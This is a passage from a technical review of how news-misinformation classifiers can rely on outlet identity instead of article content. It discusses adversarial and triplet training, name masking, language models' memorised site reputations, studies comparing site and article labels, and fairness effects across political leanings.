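where *N* is the number of articles, *L<sub>y</sub>* is the loss for predicting the label and *L<sub>m</sub>* is the loss for predicting the site. The weights of the shared layers are θ<sub>f</sub>, and those of the two outputs are θ<sub>y</sub> and θ<sub>m</sub>. Training adjusts the shared layers and the label output to make the total smaller. It adjusts the site output to make the total larger, which means making *L<sub>m</sub>* smaller. The number λ sets how much hiding the site counts. The researchers tried values from 0 to 1 and got the best results with 0.7.

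Programmers usually do this with a gradient reversal layer between the shared layers and the site output. As *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (2025) explains, this layer passes numbers forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the corrections passed back. Suppose slightly increasing one shared weight would raise the label loss at a rate of 0.5 and the site loss at a rate of 0.8. Ordinary training would reduce the weight. With λ at 0.7, the combined rate is 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.06, so training increases the weight slightly instead.

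The team discards the site output after training. Even if that output predicts the site poorly, the shared layers may still contain information about the site, because they were trained against only that output. To check, the team can freeze the shared layers and train a new site output on them.

### Training on triplets of articles

*We Can Detect Your Bias* also tried a triplet loss, which uses three articles on the same topic at a time. The first is the anchor. The "positive" article has the same political leaning as the anchor but comes from a different outlet. The "negative" comes from the anchor's outlet but has a different leaning. The loss is

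$$L = \max\left(D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \epsilon,\ 0\right)$$

where *D* is the distance between the model's lists of numbers for two articles and ε is a required margin. If the positive is 0.9 from the anchor, the negative is 0.4 away and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.7. It reaches zero once the positive is closer than the negative by at least 0.2. Grouping articles by outlet therefore increases the loss. After this stage, the researchers trained the model on the labels in the usual way.

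They tested every version on the same 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text in order:

| Training | LSTM accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, test outlets included in training | 66.17% | 79.83% |
| Ordinary, test outlets excluded | 32.30% | 36.75% |
| Adversarial, test outlets excluded | 40.57% | 46.22% |
| Triplet, test outlets excluded | 46.42% | 51.41% |

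On new outlets, a model trained the ordinary way was less accurate than always guessing the most common leaning, which would be right 41.67% of the time. The triplet loss recovered about a third of the accuracy that BERT had lost.

The size of these gains is uncertain, because the researchers trained each model only once and each test outlet accounts for 8.3 points of accuracy. BERT's gain of 9.5 points from adversarial training could come from little more than one outlet. Still, both methods helped both networks, so some of the benefit is probably real.

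The triplet loss depended heavily on relatively few articles. Each triplet includes two articles from the same outlet with different leanings, so at least one of them must differ from the outlet's own rating. Only 1,080 articles in the dataset do. The researchers used 35,017 triplets, so these articles must have appeared in at least 32 triplets each, on average.

### When the site determines every label

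In a dataset with site-level labels, two articles from one site never have different labels, so no one can build these triplets. Adversarial training is still possible, but it has a different problem. Let *Z* be the list of numbers from the shared layers, *s* the site and *y* the label. Because the site determines the label,

$$I(Z;s) = I(Z;y) + I(Z;s \mid y)$$

The first term on the right is the information that *Z* contains about the label. The second is the information that distinguishes sites with the same label. If training removed all information about the site, both terms would be zero, and the model could only guess the label.

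In practice, training doesn't have to remove everything. It takes 2 bits to identify one of the four sites, and 1 of those bits is the label. If both outputs make the best possible use of *Z*, these are the losses per article:

| What *Z* contains | Label loss | Site loss | Total with λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact site | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the label | 0 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | −0.4 |

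For any λ between 0 and 1, keeping the label and nothing else about the site gives the lowest total. Above 1, keeping nothing gives the lowest total.

A lookup table from sites to labels also outputs only the label. The shared layers could recognise site C, convert it to "unreliable" and pass on only that label. The site output couldn't distinguish C from D, and the model would reach the best possible loss without assessing the content of any article. Adversarial training may still encourage a model to use features that several sites share, but it can't prevent the model from recognising sites.

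The conflict is milder when a feature only partly predicts the label. In *Dual-Teacher De-biasing Distillation Framework for Multi-domain Fake News Detection*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2023) worked with Chinese posts on nine subjects, where the share of fake items ranged from 27.4% in finance to 76.1% in disaster news. They found that removing the correlation between subject and label also weakened the link between the text and its truthfulness. They therefore trained one model to imitate two others, one that suppresses information about the subject and one that uses it, and adjusted the balance between them during training. With site-level labels, either all of a site's articles are labelled fake or none are, so there is much less room for such a compromise.

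*We Can Detect Your Bias* shows how useful information about an outlet can be. Giving the triplet-trained BERT model a summary of the profiles of each outlet's Twitter followers raised its accuracy on new outlets from 51.41% to 72.00%.

*Generalizing to the Future* (2022) describes a related method that would have the same difficulty with site-level labels. It trains the main model together with a second model that receives only the names of people, places and other entities in an article. The second model is dropped when making predictions, so that the main model depends less on names. A version for sites would give the second model only the site. With site-level labels, that model could predict every training label, leaving the main model almost nothing to learn.

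Zhou and colleagues came closest to a direct test on site-labelled reliability data. Their classifier had done better on new sites that resembled training sites with the same label, so they built a model that directly optimised the distances between sites. In preliminary tests, it did not significantly improve on their ordinary models. They suggest that models have great difficulty finding features of reliability itself and learn features of sites instead. The lookup-table problem may also have contributed, because a model can group training sites with the same label by memorising them. Zhou and colleagues give no figures, so the result is weak evidence against the general approach.

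### Rewriting the training articles

No one seems to have published results on new sites for adversarial or triplet training meant to keep news-reliability classifiers from relying on site identity. Some recent misinformation research instead uses language models to rewrite the articles.

Wan and colleagues also ran their reversed-pairing test, in which a cue switches labels between training and testing, on three existing detectors designed to avoid shortcuts. This time they used a language model to rewrite the items to add the cue. When the cue was positive or negative sentiment, two ordinary detectors fell from about 80% accuracy to 9% and 19%, averaged over 16 datasets. The three detectors designed to avoid shortcuts fell from about 78% to between 9% and 17%, so their designs gave little or no protection.

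Their own remedy adds paraphrases, factual summaries and neutral-sentiment versions to the training data. They report that it made five classifiers consistently more resistant to the shortcuts they had inserted. A factual summary should remove much of a site's house style and boilerplate, but the experiment did not measure whether models could still recognise sites. Summaries would also remove some of the sensational language that Przybyła considers real evidence of unreliability.

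*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) comes closer to testing house style. After training a detector to withstand changes in sentiment, the researchers tested it on real articles rewritten in the style of the National Enquirer or The Sun and fake ones rewritten in the style of CNN or the New York Times. They report that it still performed well, which suggests that it didn't depend on the stylistic features that the rewriting changed. But rewriting an article doesn't change its subject, so the detector could still have used a site's choice of topics.

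## Large language models that already know the sites

The classifiers in earlier sections learned which sites are unreliable from labels that researchers gave them. A general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind chatbots, may already have learned this during pretraining, the first stage of training, when its developers train it on an enormous amount of text. That text can include a site's articles, complaints about the site, and even its MBFC rating.

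A site-disjoint split controls only the articles that the researchers themselves use for training. Suppose they train on sites A and C from the four-site example and test on B and D. A model that learns about sites only from this training can't have learned D's rating. But a language model may have learned it in pretraining and apply it when it recognises D. Often there is no training set to split, because the researchers just describe the task in a prompt (zero-shot use).

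Smaller transformers have a milder form of this problem. The one that Verhoeven and colleagues fine-tuned on misinfo-general was also pretrained on news articles, including the CC-News collection, which covers September 2016 to February 2019. But large language models have far more capacity and training text, so they can retain much more about individual sites.

### Ratings from a domain name alone

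Giving a model only domain names is a simple way to find out what it has learned about the sites. Yang and Menczer (2023) did this with 7,523 news sites in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. A 2025 revision covers nine 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each model rated a site's credibility from 0 to 1, or returned −1 if it had no information about the site.

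All nine models rated 3,077 of the sites. On these, the models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with those of human experts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation between models was 0.79, so they agreed more with each other than with the experts, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same web text. Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites. Some models also confused similar names. For example, five of the nine mistook aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

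Results for political leaning were similar. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 to place 5,877 sites on a seven-point scale. They report a correlation of 0.89 with MBFC's ratings, but GPT-4 declined to label about two thirds of the sites. Its AUC for telling politically biased sites from unbiased ones was 0.77 on the sites it labelled, but only 0.54, hardly better than guessing, when the unlabelled sites were included.

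A later study, *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026), found closer agreement with expert ratings on a much shorter list. It gave three open models the names of 47 American and German outlets, and the models' credibility ratings correlated with MBFC's at 0.80 to 0.93. The closer agreement doesn't show that models have improved, because this study used outlets prominent enough to appear in opinion surveys and took its expert ratings from a different list than the earlier study did.

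The models may also have been repeating memorised ratings. GPT-OSS 120B mentioned MBFC 88 times in its explanations, and Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that the training data of two of the three models included the expert ratings. The labels in misinfo-general also come from MBFC, so a model that has memorised those ratings can label an article just by identifying its site.

### The same text under different outlet names

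A model could have learned a site's reputation without using it when classifying an article. Swap tests, which change only the outlet's name, can show whether that reputation affects the classification.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues gave 12 language models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlet names, and asked them to choose the story with the higher journalistic standards. If only the text mattered, every outlet would win about half its comparisons. The larger models instead chose some outlets much more often than others, while smaller models had weaker preferences. Models with strong preferences tended to favour the same outlets.

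Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, measured the effect of the name against that of the text. They made images of news pages for models that accept pictures, with the masthead of one of eight real outlets on each page. Each article had two versions with the same facts. One cited named sources and public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational wording. The table shows how likely one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked about credibility, calculated from the average scores in the study:

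| Masthead | Well-sourced version | Sensational version |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, Reuters, Guardian or BBC | 99% | 83% |
| Daily Mail, Daily Mirror, Sun or National Enquirer | 27% | 1% |

The model was more likely to call an article credible when it was sensational but had a respected masthead than when it was well sourced but had a tabloid's masthead. By Liao and Cao's measure, the masthead had 1.79 times as much influence as the quality of the sourcing. A domain name without a masthead had about 1.5 times as much influence as the quality of the sourcing.

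However, the question was "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" A model that answers from the masthead is arguably doing what it was asked, so the result probably overstates how much the name would affect a judgement of the article. Liao and Cao found that the effect had the same direction with all five wordings they tried, but its size varied. The four respected outlets also appeared in a broadsheet layout and the others in a tabloid one, but layout can't explain everything because scores differed widely between outlets with the same layout.

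The effect also varied across seven models, with the masthead having between 0.44 and 3.44 times as much influence as the sourcing. In the InternVL3 family, the domain name's influence rose from 0.24 to 3.13 times that of the sourcing as the models grew from 2 to 14 billion parameters. A larger model may be better at reading an article and also rely more on who published it.

A famous name doesn't always make a report more believable. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models false claims about invented people, so the models could not know the truth. Each claim came with three identical reports, attributed either to invented outlets or to Reuters, AP and BBC News. These are the shares of 80 claims that each model accepted:

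| Model | Invented outlets | Reuters, AP and BBC News |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71% | 69% |
| phi4 14B | 90% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 50% |

The famous names never helped, and two models accepted far fewer claims with them, possibly because three major news organisations would not normally print exactly the same words. When the three reports had different wording, the famous names made almost no difference.

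Even an invented source name can influence a model. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven models preferred facts from both government agencies and newspapers to facts from named individuals or social media users. All 13 preferred a fact with any of these sources to one marked as having no source. A swap test should therefore replace a newspaper's name with one that also sounds like a newspaper. Otherwise the test measures the effect of the source type as well as the site's reputation.

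It is unclear whether an instruction can stop a model from using the outlet's name, so removing the name is more dependable. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any source, which did little and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Liao and Cao told Qwen to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, which reduced the effect of the outlet's name by 89%. The two studies used different models and tasks, so a team would have to test its instruction on its own model.

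### Reasoning models on misinfo-general

In misinfo-general, the name of each article's own publisher is already masked. Verhoeven and colleagues first gave these articles to Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, with a zero-shot prompt. Its MCC was 0.25, compared with 0.46 for their fine-tuned transformer. Kishi and colleagues also found that two fairly small language models usually did worse than a BERT model trained on the dataset the test articles came from. The language models sometimes matched or beat BERT models trained on a different dataset.

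Verhoeven and colleagues then tried two 2025 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. To limit costs, they used about 28,000 articles, two for each combination of publisher and topic and at most 120 per publisher. Each model received only the first 512 tokens of an article.

| Score | Fine-tuned transformer | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | DeepSeek's reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
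| MCC | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| F1 for reliable articles | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| F1 for unreliable articles | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Both reasoning models beat the fine-tuned transformer, even though the transformer had trained on other articles from the same sites. Their chains of thought often referred to quoted publishers and people whose reliability they had learned about in pretraining. The masking leaves other publishers' names in place, so if a report quotes the Associated Press, a reasoning model can treat the quotation as a sign of careful sourcing.

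Verhoeven and colleagues warn that the scores probably overestimate how well the reasoning models would do on unfamiliar news. The articles date from 2017 to 2022, so both models' pretraining data may have included them or other reports of the same events. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from memory and how much from better judgement of the text. But the models must have been far from recognising every site, because a model that did so and remembered each site's MBFC rating would have scored close to 1.

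Both models are now well behind the best available ones. No one seems to have published results on misinfo-general for models released in 2026.

### Testing on articles newer than the model

A team can rule out memorised articles by testing a model on articles published after its release. If the sites are also new, the model can't have learned their reputations in pretraining either:

| Test articles | Could the model remember the article? | Could it remember the site's reputation? |
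|---|---|---|
| Older than the model, established site | Yes | Yes |
| Newer than the model, established site | No | Yes |
| Newer than the model, new site | No | No |

Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, built a test set from the last two groups. They wanted to rate whole sites from their articles without using the sites' names. Their system was based on Llama 3.3, which came out in December 2024. They chose 30 sites that launched after that date and 30 established sites, using only articles published after it. MBFC rated the credibility of 20 sites as low, 20 as medium and 20 as high.

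They also checked whether Llama 3.3 could recognise the sites. In each of three runs, they gave it one random article from each site and asked for the domain name. It never guessed correctly, and tended to suggest names that suited the topic, such as vincenzosplate.com for a salmon pasta recipe from diply.com.

The system then rated the sites in three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 judged each article's accuracy, political bias and use of propaganda, and whether its title was deceptive.
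2. The system gave recent articles more weight. An article from the site's latest year counted fully, one from the year before counted half, and so on.
3. A decision tree trained on the other sites in the dataset turned the weighted results into a rating.

The system rated 55 of the 60 sites correctly, or 92%. On the whole dataset of 300 sites, many of them with older articles, it averaged 88%. With only 60 test sites, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the system did better on articles Llama 3.3 might have seen.

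Eldifrawi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, to rate the 60 sites from its own knowledge. It was right 55.7% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. On the whole dataset, it was right 58.9% of the time when they also gave it up to five articles from each site. Neither figure is directly comparable with the results of their own system, which also used web search and a decision tree trained on MBFC's ratings.

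Web search is also the main weakness of the control. To check an article's accuracy, the system searched Google for its text and gave Llama 3.3 the results as evidence. The results may well include the original page, with the site's name on it, or comments about the site. Eldifrawi and colleagues don't describe filtering these out. The naming check is limited too, because Llama 3.3 could fail to name a site and still recognise what kind of site it was.

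Methods that depend on a model's memory are also weak on new sites. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) rates outlets by asking a language model questions based on fact-checkers' criteria. When Eldifrawi and colleagues tried this method on their data, most of its errors were on the 30 new sites. Language models can invent a reputation for a site they don't know. Google's Gemma 3 described gooddaytemple.com, which MBFC rates low, as an established Californian charity with a four-star rating.

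### What masking can still do

Masking still removes the most direct way for a model to recall a site's reputation. The mask has to cover links and addresses too, since a bare domain name can influence a model nearly as much as a masthead. A test of how well a model judges an article without any reputations must also mask the names of other outlets, because reasoning models use them. Masking those names removes evidence about the article's sourcing, which will lower the score for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

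Masking can't remove an article's wording from what a model has already learned. Metales and colleagues took a random sample of 200,000 English articles from CC-News and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and would have missed many copies. So even if a program masks every name in the Daily Beacon's version of an agency story, a model may have learned the same text, names included, from the Harbor Ledger. This wouldn't necessarily reveal that the Beacon published the story, but it could reveal which agency wrote it.

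Paraphrasing the article would hide the wording but not the events. A model may recognise a well-known hoax from its plot and remember that fact-checkers rejected it. The remembered verdict is about the story rather than the site, so this isn't site leakage, but it makes a test score a poor guide to how the model would handle new stories, which have no verdict yet. Masking the people and places might prevent recognition, but it would also remove the claims that the model is supposed to judge.

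To estimate how much memory contributes, a team can compare a model's scores on masked articles published before and after its release, all from the same sites. The news will also have changed, so the team should run a small classifier, trained only on older articles, on both sets. If the language model's score falls much more than the small classifier's, it was probably relying on remembered articles or events. This comparison doesn't test whether the model remembers the sites' reputations, which would help it on both sets, so the team also needs articles from new sites. Each new model requires new test articles, because those that were too recent for Llama 3.3 may be in its successors' training data.

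## When a site's reputation is good evidence about an article

People who see a surprising headline often check who published it before deciding whether to believe it. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that moderators may do the same, perhaps before reading the article. This is reasonable because the site's record shows how accurate its earlier articles were. So a system that uses the site isn't necessarily making a mistake.

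Judging a post by its site is also faster. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of recommendations on X, labels posts by matching their links to lists of low- and high-credibility sites. It argues that a platform can act on a site's credibility when it first recommends a post, before there is a verdict on the post's claim. Looking up a site takes little work, but the lists labelled only about 2.2% of the posts in the study.

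Different raters also tend to agree about which sites are reliable. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which uses NewsGuard scores to study misinformation on social media, cites earlier findings that the scores are stable over time and consistent with other sets of ratings. But raters can agree about which sites are worst without knowing how likely an article from one of them is to be false.

If that likelihood is known, it can be combined with evidence from the text. By Bayes' rule,

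$$\frac{P(\text{false} \mid \text{site, flag})}{P(\text{true} \mid \text{site, flag})} = \frac{P(\text{false} \mid \text{site})}{P(\text{true} \mid \text{site})} \times \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{false, site})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{true, site})}$$

Suppose a text classifier flags 60% of false articles and 10% of true ones on every site, so the last ratio is 6. A flagged article has a 60% chance of being false on site C from the four-site example, where 20% of articles are false, but only about a 6% chance on a site where 1% are false. A system that ignored the site would have to treat both flagged articles alike.

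### Rating sites by who shares their links

Rating whole sites is a legitimate task, and a model built for it should learn the recurring characteristics of each site. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (August 2026), for example, tested whether a site's connections on Telegram help to predict its rating.

The researchers collected links from 24,658 English-language chats and kept 6,106 sites that had a reliability score, which combined six sets of ratings. They divided the sites into unreliable, questionable and reliable. They connected two sites if the same chats shared both more often than chance would explain, given how active the chats were and how popular the sites were. They trained graph neural networks on 4,884 of the sites and tested them on the other 1,222. These networks combine information about a site with information about the sites connected to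 it.

| Information about each site | Accuracy without the network | Accuracy with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Text of its articles | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| How its links spread, without any text | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The network helped in both cases, though these figures are for the best of three graph models. The other two reached only 0.57 with article text. Always answering "questionable" would score 0.45, so none of the models is accurate enough to replace human raters. A simpler rule that gave each site the average score of its neighbours did even worse, at 0.38.

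The researchers also warn that a single article can differ a lot from its site's average.

### The Rutgers comparison of site and article labels

In *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (2023), Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues measured how often the two kinds of label agree. They took 1,000 articles that sites in NELA-GT-2018 had published in the first ten days of February 2018, with 250 from each of four groups: left-leaning and right-leaning sites that NewsGuard rated credible, and left-leaning and right-leaning sites that it didn't.

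A journalism professor and two doctoral students, one of them a former fact-checker, practised on other articles until their ratings were reasonably consistent. The two students then split the 1,000 articles between them and checked each article's claims against fact-checking sites, official records and coverage in major newspapers. An article counted as "fake" if it was mostly false, if its headline was misleading, or if it mixed truth with at least one major claim that was misleading, exaggerated or speculative.

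They dropped articles that weren't about US politics, had no political leaning or couldn't be verified, which left 706. Of these, 44 came from CNN and NPR, which had no left or right label, so the main comparison covers 662:

| NewsGuard's rating of the site | Articles judged fake | Articles judged real | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not credible | 118 | 250 | 32% |
| Credible | 72 | 222 | 24% |

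The site and article labels matched for 340 of the 662 articles, or 51%. Lauren Feldman, one of the researchers, calls labelling articles by source "as bad an idea as just flipping a coin" in Rutgers University's *Rutgers Researchers Find Flaws in Using Source Reputation*.

This is a fair, even generous, judgement of the labels, since calling every article real would have matched the coders' judgements 71% of the time. The labels matched poorly mainly because two thirds of the articles from low-rated sites were real. NewsGuard rated Bipartisan Report not credible, for example, but the coders judged 64 of its 76 articles real.

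It goes too far as a judgement of reputation in general. The MCC between the two labels is 0.08, a weak positive correlation, and the sample makes it hard for ratings to do well. The "credible" sites in the comparison were nearly all partisan, such as Salon, National Review and News Busters. They included no news agency, and the team had left out CNN and NPR, whose 44 articles were all judged real. Comparing Reuters with a hoax site would presumably have shown a much larger difference.

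The comparison covers only 16 sites, so a single site can also change the result. Palmer Report supplied 47 of the 118 fake articles from low-rated sites. Without it, the fake share at low-rated sites would be 23%, slightly lower than at credible sites.

Site labels did much better for political leaning, where they matched the article labels 95% of the time. A partisan site's slant probably shows in almost everything it publishes, but its errors appear in only some articles.

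Park and colleagues also trained a classifier on features such as sentence structure and emotional tone. It was 74.5% accurate with article labels, compared with about 88% in their earlier work with site labels. They suggest that these features are better for recognising sites than for telling true articles from false ones. The earlier dataset was also far larger, which could explain some of the difference.

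The result is weaker than it looks, though. The paper says that always choosing the more common label would be 58.9% accurate, but by its own count 516 of the 706 articles were real, so the correct figure is 73%. The classifier had therefore learned very little about which articles were fake. The 58.9% figure seems to come from a table that swaps the numbers of real and fake right-leaning articles.

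### Training on reputation and testing on individual articles

In *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018) tested whether a model trained on site labels can classify articles that people have checked individually. They trained a word-weight model on articles from eight sources, each labelled by source as trusted news, satire, hoax or propaganda. The model's F1 was 0.75 on articles from other sites labelled the same way.

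They then tested it on two sets of individually checked articles. BuzzFeed's journalists had rated 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election, 1,090 of them mostly true. In each of BuzzFeed's rating categories, including "mostly true", the model's most common answer was "hoax". It called mostly true articles trusted only negligibly more often than mostly false ones.

The other set came from Snopes, a fact-checking site. Torabi Asr and Taboada took 312 articles linked from its pages and checked by hand whether each one made the claim Snopes had rated. Only 145 did. Most of the rest gave background or had nothing to do with the claim. The model did better on this set, and its "hoax" and "propaganda" labels corresponded well to the stories Snopes had found false.

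Their explanation is that the Snopes articles cover many topics, while the BuzzFeed articles all cover one election. A model trained on suspicious sites can learn which subjects those sites tend to cover, but this helps it tell true articles from false ones only when the two differ in subject. A third test fits this explanation, because the model gave a similar mix of labels to satirical articles and to legitimate articles on the same topics.

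The model's answers were significantly related to the checked labels in every test, so it had learned something about accuracy. But Torabi Asr and Taboada conclude that this isn't enough to predict the accuracy of most articles.

### Why the figures differ

Verhoeven and colleagues also read 157 articles from misinfo-general, chosen to cover different classes of site and political leanings, and judged whether each one, taken by itself, broke common journalistic norms. They found 30 (19%) that were probably or almost certainly not credible. Of these, 26 came from sites that MBFC lists as questionable or as conspiracy-pseudoscience. The non-credible articles from the "reliable" class all came from sites whose factual reporting MBFC rates as mixed or worse.

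This sounds much more favourable to site labels than the Rutgers result, but the two figures answer different questions:

| Study | What it measures | What counts against an article | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | How often site and article labels match | A major misleading claim, after fact-checking | 51% match |
| Torabi Asr and Taboada | How a text model trained on site labels sorts checked articles | A verdict from BuzzFeed or Snopes | Related to accuracy, but weakly on a single topic |
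| Verhoeven and colleagues | How many articles aren't credible, and where they come from | A breach of journalistic norms, judged from the article alone | 19% not credible, 26 of 30 from unreliable sites |

The figure of 26 out of 30 means that a bad article probably came from a bad site. Someone who copies a site's label onto its articles needs to know the reverse, how likely an article from a bad site is to be bad. In the Rutgers sample, 62% of the fake articles came from low-rated sites, but only 32% of the articles from low-rated sites were fake. Verhoeven and colleagues don't say how many articles they read from each class. If half of the 157 came from questionable and conspiracy sites, about a third of those would have been non-credible, close to the 32% in the Rutgers sample.

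The standards also differ. A reader who sees only the article can notice loaded language or missing sources, but not a calmly written falsehood, which fact-checking can find. Under the Rutgers rules, one misleading headline was enough for a mostly accurate article to be labeled "fake".

In both samples, then, an article from a low-rated site may well have been accurate. Site labels and labels for individual items may agree more often when the items are short posts. Park and colleagues report that Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022), in *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, found the two kinds of label highly consistent in a study of tweets.

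### Who bears the errors

Classifiers make more mistakes on some kinds of sites than on others. Bozarth and Budak tested five classifiers on sites that weren't in the training data, using articles that people had shared on Twitter during the 2016 US election. All five wrongly flagged articles from right-leaning mainstream sites more often than articles from left-leaning ones, though for one classifier the difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. Most also made this mistake more often on small credible sites than on large ones, and two made it more often on sites no more than three years old.

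The political difference was largest for a classifier called HOAX, which judges an article by which users shared it. Its false-alarm rate was 40 percentage points higher for right-leaning mainstream sites than for left-leaning ones. It also failed to flag articles from left-leaning fake-news sites 57 points more often than those from right-leaning ones. Masking the articles would have changed nothing, because HOAX doesn't use their text. Another classifier, NELA, had a false-alarm gap of only 10 points and an F1 of 0.39, compared with HOAX's 0.42, so a team could have avoided much of the bias by accepting a slightly lower F1.

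Newer results show a similar pattern. For reliable sites, Verhoeven and colleagues estimate that their transformer, trained on masked text, correctly classifies about 93% of articles from centrist sites, 86% from left-leaning sites and 79% from right-leaning sites.

Bozarth and Budak offer two explanations. The training data had few left-leaning fake-news sites, so a model could learn to associate right-leaning language with fake news. Or the labels could be wrong, because some established right-leaning outlets repeated false claims that began on fake-news sites. Their study counts any flagged article from a well-rated site as a "false alarm", even if the article is inaccurate.

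The Rutgers study's counts for each site give some support to the second explanation. These are the shares of articles that the coders judged fake:

| Sites | Rated credible | Rated not credible |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 16 of 139 (12%) | 68 of 210 (32%) |
| Right-leaning | 56 of 155 (36%) | 50 of 158 (32%) |

NewsGuard's rating was a useful guide to articles from left-leaning sites but not to those from right-leaning sites, where the credible sites had about as many fake articles as the others. In a sample like this one, a classifier that flagged some articles from credible right-leaning sites would often be correct, but a test with site-level labels would count every such flag as an error. The evidence is thin, because the sample covers ten days and few sites, and the paper describes hiding the source from the coders only when they judged political leaning.

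A credible site mistakenly flagged as fake could lose advertising income. Bozarth and Budak note that Google and Facebook have barred hundreds of fake-news sites from their advertising services. They therefore recommend a classifier with high precision for deciding which sites to bar, even if it misses many fake articles. A classifier with high recall is more suitable for listing sites for people to review.

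The ratings are contested for similar reasons. In February 2026, NewsGuard sued the US Federal Trade Commission over an investigation into alleged advertising boycotts of conservative websites (Bloomberg Government, *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts*, 2026). The commission closed the investigation in April, after three large advertising agencies agreed not to collude in using such ratings to decide where to buy advertising (The Washington Times, 2026).

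### When a site changes its name or its habits

An unreliable operator can escape a bad reputation by registering a new domain name, so a reputation is useful only while it is attached to the right site. Poynter (2019), an American journalism institute, reports that YourNewsWire did this in late 2018, when it moved to a new address and became News Punch. Fact-checkers working with Facebook had debunked its stories at least 80 times, and Facebook was showing them to fewer people. Of 45 flagged stories Poynter had identified earlier, 12 were still on the new site under the same headlines, and none of them carried a warning on Facebook.

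Other operators changed sites much more often. Maarten Schenk of Lead Stories told Poynter about a Macedonian network that launched five or six new sites a month. Facebook said it had begun to apply its penalties to new sites run by the same operator. Schenk suggested tracking advertising codes. He had noticed YourNewsWire's move because its new site used the same code as the old one.

Sites also close, and Bozarth and Budak report that over 30% of the fake-news domains active in 2016 had since done so. *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation* (2020) used an older list of low-quality sites that matched the period of its data, because newer lists would have missed many sites that were active then. A team therefore needs ratings from the same period as the articles it trains on or the links it checks.

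A classifier that recognises house style has an advantage over a list of sites when a site changes its name. If News Punch kept YourNewsWire's writers and page template, a model trained on the old site might flag the new one on its first day. But the same model could wrongly flag a site that kept its style and improved its reporting.

A site can also change while keeping its name. Verhoeven and colleagues found two sites in their data, Viral News Network and Infinite Unknown, that changed owners while NELA was collecting their articles. A rating should therefore give more weight to recent articles. Eldifrawi and colleagues predicted sites' ratings for factual reporting with 90% accuracy from counts of accurate, mixed and misleading articles. Giving recent articles more weight raised the accuracy to 95%, but the weighted version also used proportions instead of raw counts, which may explain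 part of the improvement.

### Reputation as a separate input

Keeping a site's reputation separate from the article's text resolves much of the dispute over using it. The system can look up the site's rating, score the masked article, and show the user both results or combine them by a stated rule. Readers can then check a claim about the site, such as "This site has failed many fact-checks", and the publisher can challenge it. If the site changes owners, the team can update one entry without retraining the classifier. For a new site, the lookup returns "unknown", and the user can see that the score depends only on the text.

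Some fact-checking research already uses a site's reputation as evidence. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) deals with "media background checks", short written summaries of an outlet's history, ownership, political bias and failed fact-checks. A program that checks a claim against web pages can use these summaries to select reliable pages, and people can read them too.

Producing the summaries automatically is still difficult. Nichols and colleagues collected 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, had eight language models write background checks with and without the documents, and compared the results with summaries written by MBFC's volunteers. With the documents, GPT-5-mini reproduced 27.8% of the facts in MBFC's summaries, up from 24.8% without them, and contradicted 5.5%, up from 4.8%. None of the models reached 30%, so a system that relied on such summaries would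 miss most of what the volunteers had included.

A team shouldn't use the site as evidence and then report the score as skill at judging content. Suppose a system is 78% accurate on individually checked articles, while the site's rating alone is 74% accurate and the masked text alone is 65% accurate. The 78% fairly describes the whole system, but the text has added only 4 points to the accuracy of a free list of site ratings. A paper that gave only the 78% and called the system a content classifier would mislead its readers, even if every number in it were correct.

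This comparison requires article-level labels, because the lookup always matches site-level ones.

Masking helps keep the two inputs separate, but it can't correct a wrong label. If a team trained on the Rutgers articles with NewsGuard's labels, the 64 accurate articles from Bipartisan Report would count as fake. Masking would remove the site's name but leave those labels unchanged, so the model would learn to treat accurate reporting as a sign of fake news.

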